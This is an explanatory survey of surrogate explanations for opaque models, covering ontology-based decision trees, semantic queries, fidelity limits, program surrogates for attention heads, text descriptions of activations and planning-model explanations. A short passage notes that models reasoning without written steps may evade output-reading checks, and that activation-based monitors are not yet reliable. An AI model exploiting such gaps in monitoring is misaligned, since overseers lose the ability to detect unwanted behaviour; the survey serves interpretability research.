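To see whether the new trees were easier to read, the researchers trained one network on the heart data and one on the loan data. They extracted six trees from each network, a small, a medium and a large one with each method. The largest had up to 30 tests. They recruited 63 students, friends and acquaintances as volunteers, and showed the loan trees to 34 of them and the heart trees to 29. Most had some familiarity with decision trees, and 28 had a PhD. None of the volunteers knew which trees had been built with the ontology.

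In the classification task, participants used a tree to decide a case described in full. In the inspection task, they judged statements such as the claim that education can affect the outcome for a woman. In the empowerment task, they were given a description of someone the tree rejects and asked what that person could do to change the result.

| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
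| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Average time | 43 s | 24 s |
| | Ease of understanding (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Average time | 28 s | 21 s |
| | Ease of understanding (1–5) | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Average time | 117 s | 58 s |

The advantage in the first two tasks remained after the researchers accounted for the trees' complexity. In the empowerment task, the ontology improved accuracy only for loans. When participants compared two trees side by side, they preferred the ontology-based tree at small and medium sizes, but among large trees the preference was clear only for loans.

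The study had only one tree for each combination of dataset, size and method, so some of the difference may come from those particular trees. A more basic limit is that an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, whether or not it matched the network. The study therefore shows that people read these trees faster and more accurately, but it did not test whether they could predict what the network would do.

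Others have used ontologies to make the surrogate agree more closely with the original model. Confalonieri and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, which explains individual predictions of a network that forecasts patients' next visits. It uses a medical ontology to find similar patients and create artificial ones, then trains a small tree on them. Its developers found that this could give higher fidelity than varying the data at random, but they did not test the explanations on people.

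### Rules in the terms of a knowledge graph

Trepan's tests refer to the network's own inputs, so they are of little use when those inputs mean nothing to people. For example, if a network uses the audio signal of a cough to advise whether to see a doctor, a tree of tests on sound samples would not help a physician. In *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues instead start from examples that experts have described in their own terms. These descriptions are part of a *knowledge graph*, which contains facts about individual things and the relations between them, along with an ontology that defines the terms.

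Their example has five patients. Patient 1 has a sore throat and patient 2 has dyspnoea (shortness of breath). The other three have a sore throat together with dyspnoea (patient 3), a dry cough (patient 4) or a loose cough (patient 5). In the ontology, dry and loose coughs are types of cough, and coughs and dyspnoea are both "lung findings". The classifier takes only the recordings as input and recommends that patients 3, 4 and 5 see a doctor.

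The explanation problem then becomes finding a database query that returns exactly these three patients. Such a query is *semantic* because a reasoner answers it using both the ontology and the recorded facts. The condition "has a sore throat and a lung finding" picks out the three, which no single recorded finding does. In the table below, precision is the share of patients meeting the condition whom the classifier sends to a doctor, and recall is the share of patients sent to a doctor who meet the condition.

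| Condition for "see a doctor" | Patients who meet it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat and lung finding | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cough | 4, 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sore throat | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dyspnoea | 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The search algorithm starts with one query for each patient in the target group, containing everything known about that patient. It repeatedly merges the two most similar queries into a more general one that covers both. One way of merging guarantees that the algorithm finds an exact query if one exists. If it finds no exact query, it returns approximate rules and lists the exceptions.

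Liartis and colleagues prove that a rule is correct exactly when every example its query returns belongs to the class in question. In the terms of the first section, such a rule is sound for the model on the described examples. This guarantee is stronger than a fidelity score because it rules out any false conclusion on those examples, but it does not extend to a sixth patient. Trepan can generate a new input and have the network label it instantly, whereas here an expert would have to describe each new recording. The guarantee also does not show that the classifier detects sore throats. If every patient with a sore throat had a short recording, the same rule would fit a classifier that responded only to length. Liartis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a richer vocabulary makes it easier to find a rule that fits the examples by coincidence.

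### What high fidelity leaves open

Fidelity scores do not show which cases a surrogate gets wrong, but the published figures for the Trepan trees are enough to work this out. There are only two classes, so when a tree and a network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The heart-disease network classified 94.7 percent of test cases correctly, and the loan network 86.0 percent. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures and those for the trees.

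| Tree | Fidelity | Accuracy | Only the network is right | Only the tree is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, Trepan | 89.3% | 86.0% | 9.7% | 1.1% |
| Heart, Trepan Reloaded | 88.2% | 82.8% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Loans, Trepan | 92.8% | 82.4% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Loans, Trepan Reloaded | 92.6% | 80.9% | 6.2% | 1.1% |

On the heart data, the network was right in about nine out of ten disagreements with the Trepan tree and in nearly all disagreements with the Trepan Reloaded tree. The cases the trees fail to explain are therefore mainly those in which the network does better than simple rules. Adding the ontology lowered fidelity on the heart data by about one percentage point and accuracy by about three.

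The finding by Eshbaugh in the first section, that a high-fidelity surrogate can lose a network's predictive advantage, fits this pattern. His *linearity score* measures how closely the best straight-line formula g can follow a network f:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

A score of 1 means the formula reproduces the network's predictions perfectly, and a score near 0 means it does no better than always giving their average. The formula scored 0.9186 for a network that predicted medical insurance costs. When scored the same way against the actual costs, the network got 0.87, a linear formula fitted directly to the data got 0.78, and the surrogate formula got only 0.67.

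A linear fit to the costs is by design the best linear predictor of them on the training data, so it is not surprising that the direct formula beat Eshbaugh's surrogate. Tree-learning programs, however, build a tree one test at a time and often miss the best one, so a network's labels could help. This may be why Trepan's trees beat C4.5's.

In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80 percent of the data by income and tested it on that range and on the two extremes. The linearity score was about 0.65 for both the middle and the highest incomes. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's (0.718 compared with 0.519). At the highest incomes it was 0.086 smaller, because the network itself had become much less accurate. The surrogate was therefore about equally faithful to the network in both groups,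 even though it was clearly less accurate than the network for middle incomes and more accurate for the highest.

Two surrogates can agree with the network equally often while using different features, so fidelity does not show which features the network uses. Suppose that in a bank's test data, all the home-owners and nobody else have a guarantor. The surrogates "steady income and a home" and "steady income and a guarantor" could then both have a fidelity of 100 percent. They would give opposite answers for an applicant with a steady income and a home but no guarantor. Trepan's invented inputs can distinguish the two surrogates if such an applicant is among them. The two loan trees in the 2021 study are a milder case, since they used different sets of features and their fidelity differed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

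### Surrogates that match everywhere

One way to remove the doubt about untested inputs is to require the surrogate to match the original on every input. This is most practical for ensembles of decision trees. Each test in an ensemble compares one feature with a threshold, so the thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble gives the same output everywhere inside a box. The "born-again trees" algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer searches over these boxes for the smallest single tree with the same outputs. The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of features, and ten features with nine thresholds each produce ten billion boxes.

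*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a less demanding approach by Emine and colleagues (2025), which keeps the ensemble but removes as many of its trees as possible and reweights the rest. Their algorithm builds a smaller ensemble, then searches for an input on which its prediction differs from the original's. If the search finds one, the algorithm adds that input as a constraint and tries again. When no such input exists, the two ensembles make the same prediction on every input. The smaller ensemble is still a vote among trees, so it may not be readable.

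Two methods from 2026 save more by requiring agreement with the original ensemble on fewer inputs. Yajima and Matsui require exact agreement only in a region that contains a chosen share of realistic data. Akkerman and colleagues also leave out inputs on which the original ensemble is unsure. Leaving these out suits someone who wants a faster model, but it suits explanation poorly, because people with borderline applications are among those most likely to ask for reasons.

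Neural networks do not divide their inputs into such boxes, so these methods do not apply to them directly. Researchers can simplify some small networks without changing their outputs, for example by finding units that always behave the same way, but the result is still a neural network.

### The replacement objection

The doubt that Delgrande and colleagues raised in their manifesto amounts to a dilemma. If a surrogate is accurate enough for people to rely on its explanations, the bank or hospital could let it make the decisions. Every explanation would then be exact, because the rules people read would be the rules that produced the decision. If the surrogate is not accurate enough, it misleads some of the people who rely on it. With the Trepan tree for heart disease, about one patient in nine would read the reasons for a diagnosis that the network did not make. In either case, there seems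 to be no good reason to keep an opaque model and add a readable surrogate.

According to the survey, Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should, wherever possible, use models that are readable to begin with, and that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error.

The most direct reply to the dilemma is that its two halves use different standards. A surrogate is good enough to explain the network if it agrees with it, but good enough to replace it only if it predicts real outcomes as well. Replacing the heart-disease network with its Trepan tree would raise the error rate from about 5 to 14 percent, which few hospitals would accept. For loans, the rate would rise from about 14 to 18 percent, and a bank might reasonably accept that in return for exact explanations. The reply therefore holds where the network is much more accurate. It justifies keeping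 the network, but some patients would still get wrong explanations. A hospital could at least identify some of these patients by running both models, and withhold the tree's explanation whenever the outputs differ. Even when the outputs match, the tree may have reached its output for different reasons than the network.

Another reply is that many people who need an explanation cannot replace the model. An auditor or a refused applicant has to deal with the one the bank uses, even if a better one could exist. This answers the first half of the dilemma but makes the second half more serious, because an auditor is often looking for rare misbehaviour, which a surrogate with 93 percent fidelity can miss entirely.

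The cough example suggests a third answer, which is that a surrogate cannot replace the original model if it uses concepts the original never receives as inputs, even when the two agree perfectly. The rule "sore throat and lung finding" matches the classifier on all five patients, but applying it requires a clinician's findings, while the classifier requires only a recording. The drawback of using such concepts, as Liartis and colleagues acknowledge, is a weaker link between the concepts in the rule and whatever the classifier responds to.

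In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez argues that a surrogate can be useful without being accurate. Scientists often learn from *toy models*, which are very simple and literally false. The ideal gas model, for instance, assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide, but it still helps people understand why gases behave as they do. According to Páez, a short rule list or a small tree can likewise help people understand an opaque AI system.

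The comparison is not exact. Toy and full-scale models in physics both describe the world, whereas a surrogate describes another model. Scientists hope to add the missing detail to some idealisations later, but adding all the missing detail to a surrogate would reproduce the opaque model. Other idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference, but we can't assume that a surrogate does this, since many different surrogates may fit equally well.

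Páez therefore values a surrogate for what people can do with it. In his view, people understand a system if they can use it successfully and correctly infer what it would do in other circumstances. He requires that a toy surrogate approximate the original "to a reasonable degree" and that user studies confirm people can interpret it. How much accuracy is reasonable depends on who is asking. One of his examples is a tree that other researchers extracted from a model of diabetes risk. It shows patients that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking can move them out of the high-risk group. Páez grants that such a tree provides correlations, not causes.

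This is a good defence of using surrogates to introduce people to a system. A patient who learns the three or four factors that usually matter has learned something true, even if the tree is wrong about one case in ten. The defence is weak when surrogates are used to justify individual decisions, since a refused applicant wants to know about their own case, not the usual one. Páez's standard also requires people to succeed in predicting or influencing the original model, which is stricter than the Trepan Reloaded study's practice of marking their answers against the tree. Testing his claim would mean showing people the tree and then asking them what the network will do.

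Some of his other examples support the objection more than the reply. Jung and colleagues built a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, using only age and previous failures to appear in court. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did as well as random forests (ensembles of decision trees) with 64 features. They fitted the checklist to the data rather than extracting it from an opaque model. Where such a checklist exists, a court has little reason to use the forest.

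Trepan can also be useful to someone who accepts the objection. Its trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned from the same data, so training a network and then extracting a tree can produce the readable replacement. The survey also describes a compromise, a *hybrid* model that sends each case either to readable rules or to an opaque model. The explanation is exact for the cases the rules decide, because no second model is involved. Developers can choose what share of cases the rules decide and see how much accuracy is lost. The opaque model's decisions are still as hard to explain as before.

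## Programs that stand in for attention heads in language models

Trepan's tree copies a network's outputs but not its internal workings, so the two can match for different reasons. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used short Python programs as surrogates for individual *attention heads*, the components through which a language model brings information from one word to another. They then ran the models with the programs in place of the original heads.

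### What an attention head computes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It holds a list of numbers for each token, which its layers update in turn. From these numbers, an attention head computes two vectors for each token, a *query* and a *key*. It multiplies every query by every key and turns the results into weights:

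A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k).

Q and K contain the queries and keys of all the tokens, d_k is the number of entries in each key, and softmax makes the entries in each row positive and sum to 1. Row *i* of the attention matrix A therefore contains the weight that the head gives each token for token *i*. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the *values*, and the result becomes part of the model's representation of token *i*. In "she fed the cat because it was hungry", a head might put most of the weight for "it" on "cat".

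### How a language model wrote the programs

Hayes and colleagues studied BERT (released in 2018), GPT-2 (2019), TinyLlama and Llama-3B (both 2024), which are all small by current standards. They recorded each head's attention matrices on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and kept the largest 2.5 percent of the weights. They listed these as token pairs in a prompt for another language model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In their example from a head in GPT-2's first layer, the token "followed" puts 99.8 percent of its weight on itself, and "smile" puts 99.3 percent on itself. Claude's task was to write a Python function that takes any sentence and returns its complete attention matrix.

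They scored each program by *intersection-over-union* (IoU), which compares the program's matrix Â with the real matrix A, entry by entry:

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij).

If a token's actual attention to three tokens is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all of it on the first, the minimums add up to 0.7 and the maximums to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Since every row sums to 1, a program with a score of *s* places a share 2s/(1 + s) of the attention correctly. For example, a program that scores 69 percent places about 82 percent of the attention correctly.

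Claude revised each program once, after seeing the sentences on which the program had scored best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns side by side. The researchers kept whichever version scored higher on stories held back for this purpose. The process used fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150.

The abstract and body of the paper give different numbers of programs. According to the abstract, fewer than 1,000 programs reproduce the attention patterns of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. The body gives 1,664, one for each head in all four models, which matches the head counts (144 each in BERT and GPT-2, 704 in TinyLlama and 672 in Llama-3B). Without BERT, the total is still 1,520. Many heads may share a program, which could bring the number in use below 1,000, but Hayes and colleagues do not report that number.

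### How well the programs fit

For each head, the researchers chose the highest-scoring program from the whole library written for that model. These scores averaged 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama-3B. Scores were much lower for BERT, whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which allows more complicated patterns.

These averages are uncertain. An appendix gives 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama. It also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's, which fits poorly with the main text's claim that larger models are easier to describe.

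The best program for a head was also rarely the one Claude had written for it. A different program fit better for 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads (all but six) and 99.9 percent of TinyLlama's (all but one). TinyLlama's programs scored only 28 percent on average on the heads they were written for. Claude had therefore mostly failed to work out a head's pattern from the summary, and most of the fit came from searching several hundred programs for the closest match.

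A large library of programs makes it easier to find one that fits a head for superficial reasons, as Liartis and colleagues warned about rich vocabularies, though a program's origin does not matter if it describes the head correctly. The programs easily outperform uniform and random attention, but these are weak baselines because a substantial share of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is. A program that always picks the first token would have been a harder baseline.

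Another useful control would be to repeat the search on an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. If the library fitted the heads of an untrained GPT-2 almost as well, a score of 69 percent would reveal little about what the trained model had learned.

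### Putting the programs into the models

IoU counts every misplaced unit of attention equally, but a small error can matter a lot if it removes attention from the one word the prediction depends on. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the models with a program's matrix in place of the head's own, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. They measured *perplexity*, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With 25 percent of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent on average, for instance from 10 to 11.6.

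Replacing an attention head with a program is a stronger test of the program than matching outputs from outside the model. Later layers use the program's output, so if it leaves out something they depend on, the model's predictions get worse. Errors in a surrogate that runs alongside the model don't affect those predictions.

However, any harmless replacement passes this test if the head contributes nothing, so the result has to be compared with deleting the head. The table shows when the programs began to do better than deletion.

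| Model | Perplexity on TinyStories | Question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | At every level tested | After about half of the heads |
| TinyLlama | After about a quarter of the heads | After about a third of the heads |
| Llama-3B | At every level tested | No long overlap reported |

In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did about as little harm as replacing them with programs. Hayes and colleagues think these are mostly *attention sinks*, heads that send their attention to the first token and contribute almost nothing. That replacing them did little harm is therefore not evidence that the programs captured anything the model uses.

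The same problem affects their most striking claim. On six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, physical situations and everyday reasoning, the models kept their accuracy when programs replaced 30 to 40 percent of the heads. The researchers conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of up to that share of heads. But GPT-2 did equally well with the same heads deleted, and so did TinyLlama with up to about a third of its heads deleted. Only Llama-3B's result gives the claim much support. Each test also had only 200 questions, so a loss of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

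A third condition gives better evidence that the details of a program matter. When the researchers gave heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent within the first 5 to 10 percent of heads replaced. This was worse than deleting the heads, presumably because a wrong pattern feeds misleading information to later layers. However, the categories overlapped too much to pass the researchers' check that they were distinct.

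A 16 percent rise in perplexity adds about 0.15 to a language model's *loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, which training aims to reduce. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) argued that such increases look deceptively small, because each further reduction in loss takes far more computing power. He was writing about sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a few recognisable features. He estimated that inserting one into a single layer typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. His estimate does not apply directly to attention programs, but it is a reason to report the damage they cause in terms of training computing power too.

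### What a working program leaves unexplained

The programs replace only the attention matrix. The value vectors, which determine what information moves between tokens, still come from the network's own weights. A program can therefore show that a head attends to the previous word, but not what information the head moves from that word or how later layers use it.

The program also works directly from the text, whereas a head in the twentieth layer computes its weights from the output of the nineteen layers before it. The program therefore summarises the combined effect of those layers and the head, and it may compute that effect differently. Some programs can also call spaCy, a software library whose grammatical analysis usually comes from a trained neural network. The line that finds a verb's subject in such a program is readable, but how spaCy finds it is still opaque.

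Hayes and colleagues value programs because they are readable and "formally verifiable", though they tested their programs without formally verifying any. Python programs are procedures, which the first section contrasted with knowledge bases. A person can run one on a new sentence, but no general engine can answer every question about an arbitrary Python program, such as whether it ever attends to a name. Very short programs are easier to analyse, and many of the high-scoring ones are simple.

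### Four tests for a faithful surrogate

Replacement is more informative alongside other tests. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set four conditions that a surrogate should meet before anyone calls it faithful. Their original models are networks that read a table of labelled examples, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid, and predict the label of a new row without further training. The four conditions are:

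1. The surrogate's predicted probabilities rise and fall with the model's, with a correlation of at least 0.85.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. It chooses the same class as the model, with a score of at least 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.
4. It still works after an intervention that keeps only the components of the model that the surrogate mentions.

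The correction in the third condition matters when one answer is very common. If a model and a surrogate each approve 90 percent of loans at random, they agree on 82 percent of them, but their kappa is zero. To reach a kappa of 0.8, they would have to agree on more than 96 percent of the loans.

The proposed surrogate for a model called TabPFNv2 is a vote that adds up, for each label, the attention weights the model's ninth layer gives to the rows with that label. If 0.9 of the attention goes to a borrower who repaid and 0.1 to one who defaulted, the vote gives a 90 percent chance of repayment. A second model, TabICLv2, requires a different surrogate, which averages the internal vectors of the examples in each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new row. The TabPFNv2 surrogate met all the conditions on 40 of 49 datasets, and the TabICLv2 surrogate met them on 43.

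The vote failed for a third model, Mitra. The vote's probabilities followed Mitra's closely (a correlation of 0.89), but it was 4.5 points less accurate than the model. The average gap for TabPFNv2 over all 49 datasets was larger, at 5.0 points. If Biloš and colleagues measured both results in the same way, the gap on the nine datasets where the vote failed for TabPFNv2 must average about 14 points or more. The vote became less faithful as the number of classes grew, so it describes how TabPFNv2 chooses between two classes well, but is less accurate as a description of how it chooses among ten.

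When Biloš and colleagues forced the ninth layer to attend equally to every row, TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent, no better than always guessing the most common class. This shows that the model depends on its usual attention pattern in that layer, but not that the pattern is enough by itself. They note that other parts of the last layers may contribute when there are many classes. They also tested each model's surrogate on the other model. TabICLv2's rule was 33 points less accurate than TabPFNv2 itself, and TabPFNv2's vote was almost 40 points less accurate than TabICLv2. The two models therefore needed different explanations, even though their accuracy was nearly the same.

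The attention programs meet only part of this standard. Hayes and colleagues compared patterns, overall accuracy and the effect of replacement, but did not report whether the altered models gave the same answer to each question as the originals. An altered model could get as many questions right as the original while answering many of them differently.

Biloš and colleagues are more cautious about what a surrogate establishes. They present their rules as simple descriptions of behaviour that evidence could refute, "not claims about internal computation". The rules did predict weaknesses in TabPFNv2. If the model acts like a vote, changing the labels of the rows that get the most attention should mislead it, and the change did mislead it. Hayes and colleagues could similarly use their programs to look for sentences on which a program implies that the language model will fail.

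### Programs that reproduce single mistakes

A program can also stand in for whatever produced a single answer. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that reproduce wrong answers to the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. The researchers had a language model propose changes to a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle. They ran every altered program and kept only those that produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or an AI system had given.

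In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. A common wrong answer comes from a program that picks the rightmost shape, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The method found programs for 49.1 percent of the human errors in the study and for 51.5 to 62.8 percent of the errors from four AI configurations. Among the AI configurations, the share was lowest for the most accurate and highest for the least accurate. On the puzzles where the researchers compared the two approaches, trying all of the more than 16 million possible single-line changes reproduced only about half as many human errors as the method did.

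Reproducing a wrong answer exactly is a strict check, but it covers only one answer. Errors that could be reproduced typically had two different matching programs, and the wrong grid alone is not enough to determine which rule, if either, the solver followed. Only 22.6 percent of the reproduced human errors correspond to programs that get at least one of the puzzle's examples right. For the rest, a solver who believed the program's rule would have had to overlook that it failed on every example. Some solvers may instead have understood the puzzle's rule and made a mistake applying it. LeGris and colleagues say their programs do not describe how someone arrived at a rule.

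The programs are better evidence about errors in general. On one set of puzzles, the programs for human errors were 19.1 percent shorter than the correct programs. The editing method tends to produce shorter programs, so the researchers also applied it to correct answers, where it shortened programs by only 5.2 percent. The difference suggests that people often settle for a simpler rule than the right one. The AI systems showed the same tendency, most strongly when they had little time to reason.

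### Descriptions in text instead of programs

Some researchers now doubt that a full symbolic account of large models is the best goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from this goal. The team used to try to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Another reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer be enough to catch unwanted behaviour. A year earlier, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

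*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a translation can work. One language model receives an *activation*, the list of numbers that the original model holds for one token at one layer, and writes a description of it. A second language model tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The two train together so that the rebuilt numbers match the originals as closely as possible. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Rodriguez and colleagues checked descriptions of proofs similarly, but a program could compare their certificates exactly, whereas activations match only approximately.

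The descriptions can express things that no attention program could. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

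Hayes and colleagues object that descriptions in ordinary language cannot replace a model's computations. The second language model partly removes this difficulty by turning text back into numbers. In one experiment, Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, then altered the activation by the difference between the reconstructions from the two descriptions. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. However, the edit takes effect only through another opaque network, whereas a Python program has a fixed meaning that anyone can check by running it.

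The descriptions can also be false; for a text about a royal dynasty, they might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

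A text description is a local explanation because it covers one activation in one text, whereas a program predicts where a head will attend in any sentence. An investigator asking why Claude switched to Russian therefore needs a description. Predicting whether a head will behave the same way on future inputs requires a program, although most current programs describe rather simple patterns.

Some researchers still argue that models can be understood through their parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than any that Hayes and colleagues studied, he estimates that only about 2 to 4 percent of what the neurons respond to is not yet understood. Replacing neurons with programs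 could test such interpretations. For example, one neuron in his essay responds to the Titanic, but also when "boat" is about to come next. His audit tool missed the second pattern because it checked only the preceding text. A program that looked only for mentions of the ship would make the same mistake, and running the model with that program in the neuron's place could reveal it.

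## A planning model that explains an agent's choices in the user's terms

The decision trees and programs in the previous sections explain single outputs, such as a diagnosis or a row of attention weights. An agent that plays a game or steers a vehicle makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. People watching it often want to know why it did not follow another plan that looked just as good. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a system that answers such contrastive questions using a partial planning model expressed in concepts the user supplied.

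The running example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. The agent plans to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and continue to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why it doesn't walk left through the skull, or attack the skull (an action the researchers added for this example). The agent can simulate both alternatives and find that the first ends in death and the second costs more than its own plan. But its internal representation may consist of pixels or the contents of the game's memory, where nothing corresponds to the word "skull".

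### Action models and learned concepts

Many planning programs describe actions in a format named after STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s. A state is the set of facts true at one moment. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the usual definition of an action model, which lists each action's *preconditions* (facts that must hold before the action is possible), *add effects* (facts it makes true) and *delete effects* (facts it makes false). In Blocksworld, a standard toy problem, a robot can pick up a block if its hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. The add effect is that the robot is holding the block, and the delete effects are that its hand is empty and that the block is on the table. Such a model is a knowledge base that a planner can use to find a plan and another program can use to explain why a proposed plan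 fails.

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, had already estimated action models of opaque agents by asking them a series of simple queries. Sreedharan and colleagues learn only the parts of the model that a question requires, and only for states near the two plans. Their model is therefore a local surrogate for the agent's internal model of the task, which may be a neural network or a simulator. They also let an action's cost depend on the state, which standard STRIPS models do not.

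The facts in the model are the user's own concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". The system trains a classifier for each concept, using examples of states where the concept holds and states where it does not. Trepan Reloaded took its vocabulary from an existing ontology, but here the vocabulary can come from the people who will read the explanations.

### A failed action and a costly plan

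To explain why walking left fails, the system looks for a precondition that is missing from the state in which the action failed. A precondition must hold in every state where the action works, so the search proceeds by elimination:

1. The system lists every concept that is absent from the failing state, including negated ones such as "no skull on the left". These are the candidates.
2. It takes a random walk from a state in one of the two plans to reach a nearby state.
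3. It tries the action there, using the agent's internal model. If the action works, it strikes out every candidate that is absent from that state.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. If no candidates remain, it reports that the vocabulary is insufficient. Otherwise it presents one of the survivors.

Suppose the candidate preconditions for moving left are "no skull on the left" and "on a ladder". The player can walk left along an open platform with no ladder, so a single sampled state of this kind eliminates "on a ladder". The player never walks left into a skull and survives in any sampled state, so "no skull on the left" remains. The user learns that the move failed because there was a skull on the left.

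Surviving is weak evidence for a concept that is nearly always true, so the system also computes a confidence value. Let q be the current probability that the concept is a precondition, and p the share of all sampled states in which it holds. Each time the action works in a state where the concept holds, Bayes' rule gives

q_new = q / (q + p(1 − q)).

The formula assumes that a concept unrelated to the action is as common in states where the action works as elsewhere. If q starts at 0.5, ten observations raise it to 0.999 for a concept that holds in half of all states, but only to 0.525 for one that holds in 99 percent.

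Attacking the skull is possible, so the explanation has to be about cost. The system estimates the lowest cost of an action in any state where certain concepts hold. It looks for such concepts at each step of the user's plan, starting with one per step, until the minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. In the example, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

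Both answers depend on which states the system sampled. A minimum over a sample can be too high but never too low, so one low-cost attack in an unvisited state would make the second answer false. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, describe a similar case for preconditions. A player who has a sword can get past a skull, but the first screen has no sword. A search confined to that screen therefore finds that walking left has the precondition "not next to a skull", while the condition for the whole game is "not next to a skull, or has a sword". The rule that walking left next to a skull always fails is sound only for the first screen.

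### Experiments and user studies

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the system on seven alternative plans they had produced by playing the games. Four were plans that failed in Montezuma's Revenge. The other three came from variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In the first variant, pushing fails unless the player has turned on a switch. In the second, a push costs 10 instead of 1 if the switch is off, and in the third, it costs 10 if the player pushes from a pink cell. The researchers wrote ten concepts for each Montezuma screen, and students who had tried the Sokoban games suggested the concepts for Sokoban. On average, the classifiers were right in more than 99 percent of test states.

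The search found the right precondition or cost in all seven cases. Its average confidence was above 0.99 for the costs, but 0.86 for one Montezuma failure and only about 0.5 for the other three, whose preconditions hold almost everywhere. The calculation rates each concept separately, so ruling out the other candidates does not raise the confidence in the one that remains. A system that withheld explanations with confidence below 0.9 would have withheld four correct ones.

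In the first user study, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation of a failed action that named the missing precondition to one that reported only which action had failed and where. Another 20 students compared an explanation of costs in terms of concepts with a list of the exact cost of each step. According to the main text, 16 preferred the concepts, but an appendix gives 14. A result of 16 would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.01), while 14 would not be very surprising (p ≈ 0.12). Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for failures and 3.2 for costs.

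Another 60 students played the Sokoban variant in which pushing requires the switch. Whenever a push failed, one group saw the missing precondition and the other saw a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the screen that an AI agent relies on. The researchers excluded 12 players who did not report looking at the explanations.

| Explanation | Players | Average time to finish | Average steps |
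|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 s | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 s | 53 |

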